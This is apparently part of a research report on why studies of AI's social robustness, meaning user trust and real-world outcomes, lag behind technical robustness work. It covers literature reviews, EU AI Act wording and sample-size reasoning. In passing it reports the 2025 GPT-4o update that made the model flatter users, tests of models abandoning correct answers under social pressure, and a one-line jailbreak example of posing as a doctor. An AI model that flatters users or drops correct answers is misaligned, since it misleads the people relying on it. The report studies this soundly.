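An earlier analysis, *Who Cares About Trust*, published in July 2023 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used clusters of related research instead of single papers, so it also covered papers that never use the key terms. It found that reliability, safety and robustness were spread widely across AI research, while transparency, explainability and privacy were concentrated in fewer clusters. The wide spread may partly reflect routine reporting, since an engineer can add a robustness score to a paper about something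 else. Such reporting is a sign of a mature measure, and no social measure is reported as routinely.

Technical subjects are a minority among papers chosen because they are about trust. Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in AI*, sorted 329 papers by theme. They placed 53 under explainability and transparency, 31 under the effect of trust on whether people accept AI, and 22 under technical measures such as safety, accuracy and robustness. Only nine dealt with fairness and five with accountability. These counts depend partly on the search, which paired the word "trust" with each of several themes. They still show how much the choice of papers affects the answer, because a reviewer who starts from AI papers finds mostly technical terms rather than work about people.

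### Two conferences on AI ethics

The scoping review *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (preprint October 2025, journal version March 2026) covers the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), two conferences where social research should be easy to find.

The reviewers retrieved 241 articles, published between 2018 and 2025, that contained the word "trustworthiness" outside their reference lists. They removed six extended abstracts and 192 articles that did not meet their criteria, which left 43 to analyse. Three researchers independently coded a quarter of the papers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.91 after they discussed their differences and recoded, though another team might interpret the papers differently.

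They sorted the papers' ideas of trustworthiness into seven themes:

| Theme | Papers, of 43 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 11 |
| Ethics, including fairness | 9 |
| Established models of trust and standard definitions | 9 |
| Wider effects on society, including regulation and accountability | 7 |
| Benchmarks, audits and compliance | 4 |
| How human a system seems | 3 |
| Reliability and technical robustness | 3 |

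The numbers add up to more than 43 because some papers fit several themes. The share that counts as social depends on which themes are included. Wider effects on society are a theme in 16 per cent of the papers. Adding ethics brings the share to 37 per cent, and transparency could count as either social or technical. Technical robustness accounts for 7 per cent. The papers were also usually about people's trust, that of a particular system's users in 20 papers and that of citizens in 12.

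These figures do not fit well with the review's conclusion that research often emphasises "technical precision at the expense of social and ethical considerations", since technical robustness was a minor theme by this measure. The researchers' methods support the conclusion better. In 34 of the 43 papers, they did not explicitly verify or validate their claims about trustworthiness, and in the other nine they relied on controlled settings. In 32 papers, the values that a system was meant to serve did not carry over directly into what it achieved. The most common reason, found in ten papers, was a poor fit between the system and its social, cultural or institutional surroundings. The gap at these conferences is therefore more a lack of evidence about how systems affect people than a lack of interest in people.

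The review's selection rules limit what can be inferred from it about AI research in general. A keyword search for "trustworthiness" misses a paper about how nurses use a screening tool if the researchers never use the word. The reviewers also excluded papers that discuss trustworthiness without measuring it or making it measurable, which probably removed philosophical and sociological work more often than engineering. Before this exclusion, they used software to analyse the 235 articles and found four topics: transparency and accountability (85 articles), explanations and human decisions (72), fairness (49) and ethics (29). None of them centred on robustness. This is roughly what one would expect, since both conferences exist to discuss ethics and society, and it is little evidence of what appears at the much larger conferences where engineers publish most of their work.

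### Older work on people and machines

The strongest evidence against the claim comes from research on user trust that began before anyone spoke of "trustworthy AI". The two ethics conferences date from 2018 and the European guidelines from 2019, but Parasuraman and Riley described the misuse and disuse of automation in 1997, and Lee and See explained calibrated trust in 2004. Bauhs and Cooke published their experiment on people's confidence in an expert system in 1994, the same year as Marsh's thesis on computational trust, so user trust has been studied for at least as long as computational trust.

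Benk and colleagues leave much of this older work out of their count. They exclude traditional automation because it doesn't learn, and studies that measure reliance but not trust. Yet the newer research depends on the older work, with 299 of the 1,156 studies citing Lee and See's paper and 116 citing Parasuraman and Riley's. A count that included autopilots, factory controllers and alarm systems would be larger, perhaps much larger, and would include some of the closest parallels to the district hospital's night staff.

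In robotics, people's trust appears to be a larger subject than computational trust, as Vinanzi and colleagues report. For many years, they write, this research focused on what raises or lowers people's trust. They don't count those studies, but figures from Benk and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Their collection includes 237 articles from the field, 148 in human-robot interaction and 89 in robotics, while Vinanzi and colleagues found 101 papers with tested computational models of trust.

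The ratio of more than two to one is approximate. The first count covers 24 years and the second 11, though the growth in trust studies suggests that most of the 237 fall within the shorter period. A paper that models a robot's estimate of trust and also asks participants how much they trusted the robot could be counted in both. The first count also sorts articles by research field, so some of the 237 may concern other kinds of AI. But the two reviews' numbers support the same conclusion, even though the reviews used different search terms for different purposes.

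These counts don't show whether the social side has been studied less outside robotics. Vinanzi and colleagues left out the fields that study reputation systems, and Benk and colleagues designed their search to find studies with human participants. A fair comparison would need a count of all the papers in which software calculates trust, from auction sites to peer-to-peer networks, screened as strictly as the studies of people. If that count were several thousand, the claim by Sousa and colleagues would be much more plausible than it is for robots.

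### Definitions and measures

Researchers who study technical robustness largely agree on what the word means. Most of the 50 robustness papers that Toney-Wails and colleagues examined used it in NIST's sense of maintaining performance under varied circumstances. The papers frequently reported robustness relative to another method, so researchers agree more on the idea than on how much robustness is enough. Other technical terms are less settled. For example, Amazon defines explainability and interpretability in almost the opposite way from NIST.

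Trust is even less well defined. Benk and colleagues cite a comparison of 72 definitions of trust between people, in which researchers found 273 related terms. The most-cited paper in the collection of AI studies presents LIME, a method for explaining a model's predictions. By May 2023 it had 9,120 citations, thirteen times as many as the next paper. The LIME researchers asked participants questions such as whether they would trust a given prediction, but never defined trust. Newcomers who follow their example will learn to measure trust without defining it.

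Agreement on a measure can also be misleading. Of the 1,156 studies, 156 cite the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, which makes it one of the field's most influential works, although its creators did not validate it. Using the same doubtful scale makes studies easier to compare but doesn't make their results correct.

Researchers disagree about whether better definitions would help. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), which draws on a discussion among institute leaders at George Washington University, argues that people disagree about "trustworthy AI" because they hold different worldviews. On that view, a committee that wrote a sharper definition would only be choosing one of those worldviews. Toney-Wails and colleagues are more hopeful, because they found broad agreement across governments and researchers, with differences in wording that both could overcome. But the five countries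 they studied all follow the same AI recommendation from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, so the agreement is not very surprising. Their study also compares individual terms, such as privacy and security. People with different worldviews could agree on every term and still disagree about which matters most when they conflict.

Social research lags behind technical robustness in its definitions, but the evidence doesn't show that it lags behind computational trust. The term "computational trust" has at least three uses, and an exact formula for one of them, such as the beta reputation score, doesn't mean that the field agrees on a definition.

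### Evaluating systems in use

A model's test scores, its effects on users and its effects on society need different kinds of evaluation. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) calls these three layers capability, human interaction and systemic impact, and uses misinformation as an example of a risk that needs all three. At the first layer, a tester could count a chatbot's false statements. At the second, the tester could check whether readers believe them. At the third, the tester might track whether false beliefs spread through a town before an election. A "sociotechnical gap" results when evaluators look only at the technical parts.

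Some tests since 2023 have included people without measuring what happened to them. OpenAI's 2025 trial of the flattering GPT-4o update reached the second layer, but it measured whether users liked the model. NIST's pilot also reached that layer, with only 19 field testers and no follow-up. Both organisations had the money and expertise to do more but stopped at satisfaction and ratings, so it seems unlikely that most smaller ones measure outcomes.

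This argument rests on prominent cases and could be wrong. Hospitals and companies may run internal checks that they never publish. A hospital that tracks treatment times before and after it buys a model has done the most relevant test, even if it calls this quality control. The 34 conference papers without validation don't settle the question, because many were not meant to evaluate a deployed system. The third claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the first two.

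Computational trust isn't clearly ahead in practical use. Some of its methods are in everyday use, such as the reputation scores that online markets have long used. But Vinanzi and colleagues cite earlier work which found that researchers seldom use models of human trust to change a robot's behaviour during an interaction, although some have recently begun to. A model that predicts trust but never affects what the robot does isn't much closer to practical use than a questionnaire.

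### How the answer changes with the meaning

"The social side" can refer to user trust, the results people get, or a model's resistance to social pressure. Each has a different natural comparison, and user trust has two.

| Social side | Compared with | Fewer publications? | Less agreement? | Less use in evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User trust | Technical robustness | Yes, by a wide margin | Yes | Unclear, since companies often ask users for ratings |
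| User trust | Computational trust | No for robots, unknown elsewhere | Not shown | Not shown |
| Results in use | Technical robustness | Very probably | Yes | Probably |
| Resistance to social pressure | Resistance to adversarial examples | Probably | Somewhat | Unclear |

Resistance to social pressure is the newest of these subjects. The tests by Celebi and colleagues and in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* date from 2025 and 2026, while Carlini had counted more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples by 2019, so the newer subject probably hasn't caught up. Measurement is less of a problem, because testers can count how many correct answers a model abandons, though they don't share a pass mark. OpenAI has also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch. However, these are tests of technical robustness, so a hospital could not learn from more of them how its patients will fare.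 Research on social pressure also overlaps with adversarial research. A prompt in which someone pretends to be a doctor to get a dangerous answer is both social pressure and a jailbreak, so a list of attacks might include it.

Whether user trust has been studied less depends on the comparison. The 1,156 studies are few compared with the literature on adversarial examples, but many compared with the 101 computational models a roboticist might consider. Both comparisons use sound figures, which may be why writers in neighbouring fields each describe their own subject as overlooked.

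Results in use are the area most likely to have really been neglected, but research on them is also the hardest to count. Even the 22 careful studies of reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed measured only whether people made good decisions, and not what followed from them. The Oxford trial also ended with a decision. Some of the missing evidence may exist in medicine, aviation or public administration, under names that a search for "AI" and "trust" or "robustness" would miss. To count it, a reviewer would have to look for studies that compare an outcome, such as treatment times or missed deadlines, before and after a change in users or setting. It would take thousands of such studies to match the work on adversarial examples alone.

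## Explanations for the lag

Studies of people's trust in AI are fairly common, but studies of the results people get from AI seem to be rare. A good explanation for the lag has to fit both facts. For example, the idea that AI researchers avoid studying people at all is hard to reconcile with the 1,156 trust studies that Benk and colleagues collected. Of the six explanations worth considering, only one is supported by large-scale data.

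### What researchers can score

Social robustness may be studied less because it is harder to benchmark. A doctoral student who works on noisy images can download a test set, run her model overnight and show that it beats the previous best by two points, but a student who wants to know whether night staff act on alarms has no such test. If reviewers want comparable numbers, the work on images is easier to publish, and other students will choose similar topics.

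*Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* (Tropmann-Frick, Gille et al., 2025) links computer scientists' priorities to what can be measured. It divides responsible AI into six dimensions and describes two of them, trustworthiness and human-centredness, as only "partially measurable". Computer scientists "accordingly" tend to focus on the other four (ethical and legal alignment, explainability, privacy and security). The paper offers no data for this causal claim. A specialist from each discipline wrote the part on that discipline, so the claim is an insider's view of computer science.

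*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) suggests that when a research community puts too much weight on performance measures, later researchers pursue performance too, which gives the field even less reason to develop other measures. *Challenges and efforts in managing AI trustworthiness risks* (2024) criticizes work on managing AI risks for neglecting human factors and proposing no metrics for social threats. NIST's pilot index, even if flawed, has since weakened that criticism.

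However, same-day treatment is about as easy to count as correct diagnoses, and a hospital may already record it. Anyone can rerun a test of diagnostic accuracy by downloading the same X-rays, but other researchers can't recreate the district hospital's night shift to rerun a test of same-day treatment. Part of the explanation is therefore how much such studies cost and who holds the records.

The lack of measures for results in use could also be a consequence of low interest rather than its cause. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues list several measures of fairness, such as whether a model's predictions are distributed similarly across groups. Fairness is a social concern, and researchers presumably devised those measures because they already cared about it.

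The trust studies give the explanation some support. A ready-made questionnaire attracted a lot of research even though its creators had not validated it, which suggests that researchers care more about having a measure than about whether it is valid. A proper test would compare the number of publications on various topics before and after each topic acquired a shared measure. If publications usually rose sharply before the measure existed, the explanation would be wrong.

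### The price of a study with people

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new shift pattern has cut the share of pneumonia patients treated the same day from 88 to 83 per cent. A standard formula gives the number of patients it needs in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two treatment rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real drop of this size. The answer is about 774 patients before the change and 774 after it. If the hospital sees two pneumonia patients a day, each period will last nearly 13 months.

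Technical robustness is much easier to test than social robustness. An engineer can give a model the same image with and without noise, but nobody can treat the same patient twice under two shift patterns. Engineers can also repeat experiments without recruiting anyone. Coakley and Gundersen trained models 18,600 times for one paper, while the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues had 50 physicians. Studies with patients usually also need approval from an ethics committee, which delays them further.

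The model a study tests may be out of date by the time the study is published, as happened with the Oxford trial. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the British research network RAi UK, says that evaluations of trustworthiness depend so heavily on manual work that they delay the assessment of new systems.

These costs are highest for small effects. If the treatment rate had fallen from 88 to 61 per cent, as in the district hospital, the same formula would require only 37 patients in each period, or less than three weeks of admissions, so a hospital could detect a failure of that size cheaply. The figure is optimistic, because patients on one ward aren't independent of each other and something else may change in the same month. Even so, cost can't explain why a hospital that already records treatment times would fail to look at them.

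The worry about outdated models is also only partly justified. A new model may ask better questions or make fewer mistakes, so an older model's success rate is a poor guide to how it will perform. Findings about people stay useful for longer. AI researchers still rely heavily on Lee and See's 2004 account of trust in automation.

Differences in effort could explain why researchers have studied trust more than outcomes. Showing volunteers a video and asking whether they trust the system in it takes a few minutes, while following patients until they get treatment takes months and a hospital's cooperation. But nobody seems to have checked whether effort determines what researchers choose to study. One way to check would be to look at places where outcomes are unusually easy to study, such as health services with good electronic records. If outcome studies are just as rare there, effort isn't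 the main obstacle.

### Who does the research, and for what reward

Another explanation is that computer scientists do most of the research on AI models. Their field rewards better performance, and the people trained to study hospitals or offices work in other departments and publish elsewhere.

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences. Only 15 per cent justified their project by connecting it to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed its potential for harm. An earlier version of the study, cited in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, found that 87 per cent of the papers expressed performance as a value. Highly cited papers are reasonable evidence of what a field rewards, though they may not resemble its ordinary work. All the papers date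 from before the middle of 2021, so they are evidence about the field's past.

*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) adds that even technical values such as accuracy aren't politically neutral. For example, an engineer who judges a model by its overall accuracy has decided that a mistake about a patient with a rare disease counts no more than any other, though she may never have seen this as a decision.

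Abstraction, a basic habit in computer science, may have a similar effect. Programmers describe a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it, which lets them reuse it elsewhere. Describing the pneumonia model this way leaves out the nurses, the shift pattern and the radiologist who phones the ward. In 2019, Selbst and colleagues warned about moving systems to new contexts. Their argument is about how engineers think, and they did not measure what engineers publish.

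The best data come from Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*. They collected 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024 and inferred each author's discipline from their earlier publications. They trained software on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to recognise when a paper expresses ethical values or concern about a social problem.

| | Teams of computer scientists only | Teams with social scientists or humanities scholars |
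|---|---|---|
| Sentences with societal content, average per paper | 7.8% | 20.9% |
| Papers whose main question is societal | 8% | 35% |
| Share of all societal content in 2014 | 49.0% | 25.7% |
| Share of all societal content in 2024 | 71.2% | 3.8% |

The second column covers teams without natural scientists or medical researchers, whom Markus and colleagues counted separately. The first two rows support the explanation because they show that a team's disciplines are correlated with its choice of topic. The difference remained after Markus and colleagues allowed for year, subfield, team size and length of paper. This doesn't prove that social scientists change what a team studies, since a computer scientist who has already decided to work on misinformation may look for a sociologist to join her.

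The last two rows are evidence against a strong version of the explanation. Teams made up only of computer scientists now produce most of the societal content, so their training doesn't prevent them from studying social questions. Markus and colleagues suggest several reasons for the shift, including a move from basic methods to applications and the rise of computational social science, whose researchers may count as computer scientists.

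The exact percentages may be unreliable. According to the study's text, interdisciplinary teams consistently made up about 75 per cent of the total, but according to its chart caption, teams of computer scientists wrote most of the papers every year. The software also classified 26 per cent of all sentences as societal, which is higher than the average for any type of team. Longer papers with more societal content could explain part of the second discrepancy. The gap between 8 and 35 per cent is still probably too large to be an artefact.

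A more serious limitation is that societal content is not the same as research on social robustness. One example given of societal content is a sentence stating that models for classifying hate speech "are not robust enough for practical applications". A paper could contain many such sentences and still report only accuracy scores. The data therefore show who writes about social problems, but not who measures how AI systems affect people.

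Citation studies could show whether knowledge moves between the fields, but the available ones measure slightly different things. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) finds that almost 75 per cent of research using AI, across all fields, cites at least one work from computer science, compared with under 30 per cent of other research. This shows that other disciplines borrow from computer science, but not whether computer science borrows from them. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) rates machine learning as the most interdisciplinary part of AI, at about 1.9 on an index where the other parts score about 1.5. But engineering and statistics also count as other disciplines, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean contact with people who study users.

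*How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026) classifies 950 citations in papers that combine language technology with social science. Those papers tend to cite other disciplines for ideas and claims, and their own discipline for methods. If the same is true of research on trust, a computer scientist may well cite Lee and See for the idea of calibrated trust and then run the kind of test computer science already uses.

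Changing the formal requirements without changing the rewards seems to achieve little. When some conferences began asking for statements about ethics or social impact, researchers often opted out or wrote very little, according to studies summarised by Markus and colleagues. They also emphasised benefits over risks, possibly because they expected reviewers to read the statements. Many said they were unsure how to approach ethical questions. The RAi UK white paper blames training, claiming that computing courses largely omit ethics, but it gives no figures.

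The main difficulty for this explanation is that technology-focused fields produced more than half of the trust studies, so engineers evidently do study users. The explanation can still hold if it is about rewards more than disciplines, since an engineer can get a publishable result from a questionnaire at the end of an experiment but may not get one from a year in a hospital. It would be wrong if research groups that gained a social scientist by chance, for instance through a merger of departments, kept choosing the same questions and methods.

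### Who holds the records

Independent researchers can attack a model through its public interface, or download its weights if the developer has released them, but they can't read other people's conversations with it. If only the company knows how people use its chatbot, they can study the chatbot's technical robustness much more easily than its effects in use.

Markus and colleagues mention that work inside companies often lacks transparency, and that their own collection leaves much of it out. Companies publish some accounts of use, such as OpenAI's two statements in 2025 about the GPT-4o update that made the model's responses flattering. But those statements left out the number of people who acted on bad advice, which an outside researcher would most need. They are also one company's account of one incident, so they can't establish what the industry as a whole discloses.

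A company's records may not contain the outcome. If a tenant asks a chatbot how to contest a rent increase, the company can see the question and the answer, but not whether the objection reached the office before the deadline. The city has that information, as the hospital does for the pneumonia model. Full access to chat logs would show researchers which facts people leave out and how they react to a wrong answer, but researchers would still have to get the outcome from someone else.

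Company researchers also have access that others lack, at least in principle. Birhane and colleagues found increasingly close ties between highly cited papers and technology companies, yet the papers emphasized performance. Lawyers or managers may stop company researchers from publishing what they know about users. These researchers may also be no more interested in outcomes than anyone else.

Researchers outside companies can sometimes manage without company records. The Oxford team recruited its own participants, and Beede and colleagues went to the clinics. These workarounds take time, so restricted access probably slows research on results in use, but no one has tested whether it prevents much of that research. If a large company gave outside researchers its records and a way to follow up with users, and few researchers used them, restricted access would look like a minor cause of the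 lag.

### A term nobody has fixed

One explanation is that the social side lags because each team defines its subject afresh, so nobody can build on anyone else's results. For example, two hospitals can't combine their findings if one uses "robust" for steady accuracy and the other for steady treatment rates. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues write that ambiguous concepts of trust handicap the design, assessment and governance of AI. The RAi UK white paper says that the lack of agreed definitions of trustworthiness hampers consistent evaluation, but neither source tests the claim.

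There is good evidence that vagueness does not prevent research. "Trust" is at least as vague as "social robustness", yet researchers have published more than a thousand studies of it. The EU's AI Act does not define "robustness", as Nolte and colleagues point out, but engineers had been studying it for years before the Act existed.

A weaker and more plausible claim is that vagueness keeps results from accumulating. But Vaccaro and colleagues were able to pool many experiments in which people worked with AI, because those experiments all compared the performance of people, of the AI and of both together. They needed this common comparison, and it didn't matter much what each team had called its subject. A study of same-day treatment could likewise be useful to another hospital without using the words "social robustness".

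Tropmann-Frick and colleagues' own proposal is also in tension with the explanation. They recommend treating trust as a "boundary concept", which lets people from different disciplines cooperate while each keeps their own understanding of it. If that works, a shared definition can't be essential.

Vagueness may be a result of the lag as well as a cause. Fields often settle their terms only after much research has shown which distinctions matter. The case for vagueness as a cause would be stronger if subjects that adopted a common definition then began to combine their results much faster than similar subjects that hadn't.

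### How "technical and social" became "technical"

The last explanation concerns official categories. If regulators and surveys file robustness under technical matters, engineers may conclude that a technical test covers it. The European documents, whose history Nolte and colleagues partly reconstruct, show how the category narrowed:

1. In 2019, the Commission's expert group asked for both technical and social robustness, but named only the technical kind in its list of requirements.
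2. In a 2020 White Paper, the Commission elaborated on the guidelines and placed resistance to attacks under "robustness and accuracy".
3. In its first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, it separated accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and moved resistance to attacks to cybersecurity.
4. Article 15 of the final Act keeps these three requirements for high-risk systems. Its binding text says "robustness", while two of the recitals, which explain the law without binding anyone, say "technical robustness".
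5. The draft European standard prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, is supposed to supply the details.

The standard matters because a company that follows an approved one can presume it complies with the corresponding part of the law. It was still a draft in December, when AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, revised its guide to robustness. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

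Article 15 retains part of the social side. It requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons", and it requires organisational as well as technical measures. Nolte and colleagues think that "technical robustness" in the recitals may simply be left over from the 2019 guidelines. They also consider whether Article 15 covers some non-technical robustness, perhaps through the organisational measures, and they want future standards to settle the question.

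Much may also depend on how a vendor describes its product, because the Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. If the pneumonia model's stated purpose is to flag cases, 90 out of 100 at the district hospital is steady performance, but if it is to get patients treated sooner, the 61 treated the same day should count too. A vendor therefore has good reason to state the purpose narrowly.

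Article 14, on human oversight, addresses over-reliance by requiring that the people overseeing a high-risk system can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This bias is a concern of social robustness, but being aware of it doesn't guarantee that people resist it. The night staff at the district hospital also have the opposite problem of ignoring the system.

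AESIA's guide shows how a regulator might turn Article 15 into practice. In one example, a company tests its system for detecting false reports by changing 5 per cent of the words in a report at random and checking whether the system still classifies it the same way. This test measures technical robustness, but not whether officials stop reading a report once the system has flagged it. But the guide also covers the social side. It tells developers to consult different stakeholders before they build anything, and to distinguish a system's own errors from misuse and from wrong assumptions about its users. In another example, a system ranks employees for promotion and lists those with incomplete records so that staff can correct the records.

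Research surveys have narrowed the term as well. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, sort its principles by perspective:

| Perspective | What trustworthy AI should be |
|---|---|
| Technical | Accurate, robust and open to explanation |
| User | Safe, easy to use, there when needed, careful with private data and under people's control |
| Social | Lawful, ethical and fair, with clear responsibility for failures and little harm to the environment |

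Robustness appears only in the first row, so a reader wouldn't guess that it could also matter to users or society. Liu and colleagues do say that the three perspectives complement each other, and they present their survey as a computational one. They leave human agency and oversight for future work because little had been written about it, especially about computational methods. A survey can thus omit a topic because few people have studied it, and newcomers who rely on the survey may then overlook the topic too.

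Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, repeat the demand for robustness from a technical and a social perspective. They then break it down, together with law and ethics, into seven "technical requirements", which include societal well-being but only the technical kind of robustness. Coakley and Gundersen leave out the social half, describing the expert group's third pillar as "technical robustness" before turning to variation between training runs. A paper on that subject need not cover social robustness, but readers who know the guidelines only from this paper would not learn that the guidelines include it.

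The change of wording is well documented, but its effect on research is not. Carlini had counted more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples by November 2019, seven months after the guidelines appeared, so engineers must have begun most of that work earlier. The lag therefore began before the official categories existed, and they can't have caused it, though they may have helped to prolong it. They will probably matter more once companies test their systems against an approved standard.

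A comparison with the United States could test whether the way official documents categorize robustness affects what researchers study. Since 2023, NIST's description of robustness has covered harm to people when systems operate in unexpected settings. If categories matter, studies of AI systems' effects in use should have grown faster among researchers who work with NIST's framework than among those who follow the European documents. If there is no such difference, the wording probably matters little.

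### Was it reasonable to begin with the model?

Some engineers might see nothing wrong with the social side's lag. They could argue that it made sense to repair the model first, because a model that fails technically can't be robust in use. Liu and colleagues call accuracy the "first and most basic motivation" for building AI systems.

The argument needs a small correction, because a result can be robust despite a bad model, although the model can't be what makes it robust. At East hospital, for example, a radiologist's second reading kept the treatment rate steady.

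With that correction, the argument is sound for weak models. In the earlier calculation for a health chatbot, people supplied the needed facts 70 per cent of the time and acted on 60 per cent of the correct answers. Suppose the model were right only 40 per cent of the time, instead of 95:

| | Success at the start | 20 points more accuracy | 20 points more uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, 40% correct | 17% | 25% | 22% |
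| Strong model, 95% correct | 40% | Impossible; 5 points more gives 42% | 53% |

When these two rates are multiplied, a one-point gain helps most if it is in the lower rate. For the weak model, the lower rate is its accuracy, and for the strong one it is people's use of correct answers. Researchers ten years ago may well have been right to put accuracy first. That choice is harder to defend for tasks that models already do very well without users, such as identifying a relevant condition in the Oxford scenarios.

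Studying users only after a model is ready can delay the discovery of practical problems. In the Thai clinics, nobody saw the effects of slow internet connections and long journeys until the model had matched specialists. Fieldwork with a less accurate model, or with no model at all, could have revealed both problems earlier. Knowledge about people also takes years to build up, so a field that starts gathering it only when its models are ready will have little of that knowledge when it is most needed.

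This is a reason to study the model first, but it does not show why researchers did so. They may have begun with the model because it was the weakest part of the system, or because it was what they knew how to study.

### How strong the evidence is

| Rank | Explanation | What researchers have tested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disciplines and rewards | Which values papers express, and which teams write about society | Interest in a topic may determine the team |
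| 2 | Cost and speed | Not the effect on choice of topic, though the costs themselves are clear | Large failures are cheap to detect |
| 3 | Measurability | Nothing directly; there are insiders' accounts | Interest may come before measures |
| 4 | Classification | The change of wording, but not its effect | The lag is older than the wording |
| 5 | Access to records | Nothing directly | Companies often don't know the outcome |
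| 6 | Vagueness | Nothing directly | Vague terms haven't held back research on trust |

The causes are ranked by the strength of their evidence, which may differ from how much each one matters. For example, cost explains better than disciplines do why researchers use questionnaires much more often than they follow patients. Disciplines and rewards rank only narrowly ahead, because their evidence comes from one large study of a related question and an older study of 100 papers.

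Hospitals that already record treatment times would be a good place to separate these causes. The hospital has both the measure and the records, collecting the data costs little, and researchers don't need to agree on what "social robustness" means. If researchers with permission to use such records still test only the model, their training and rewards are the most likely reason.
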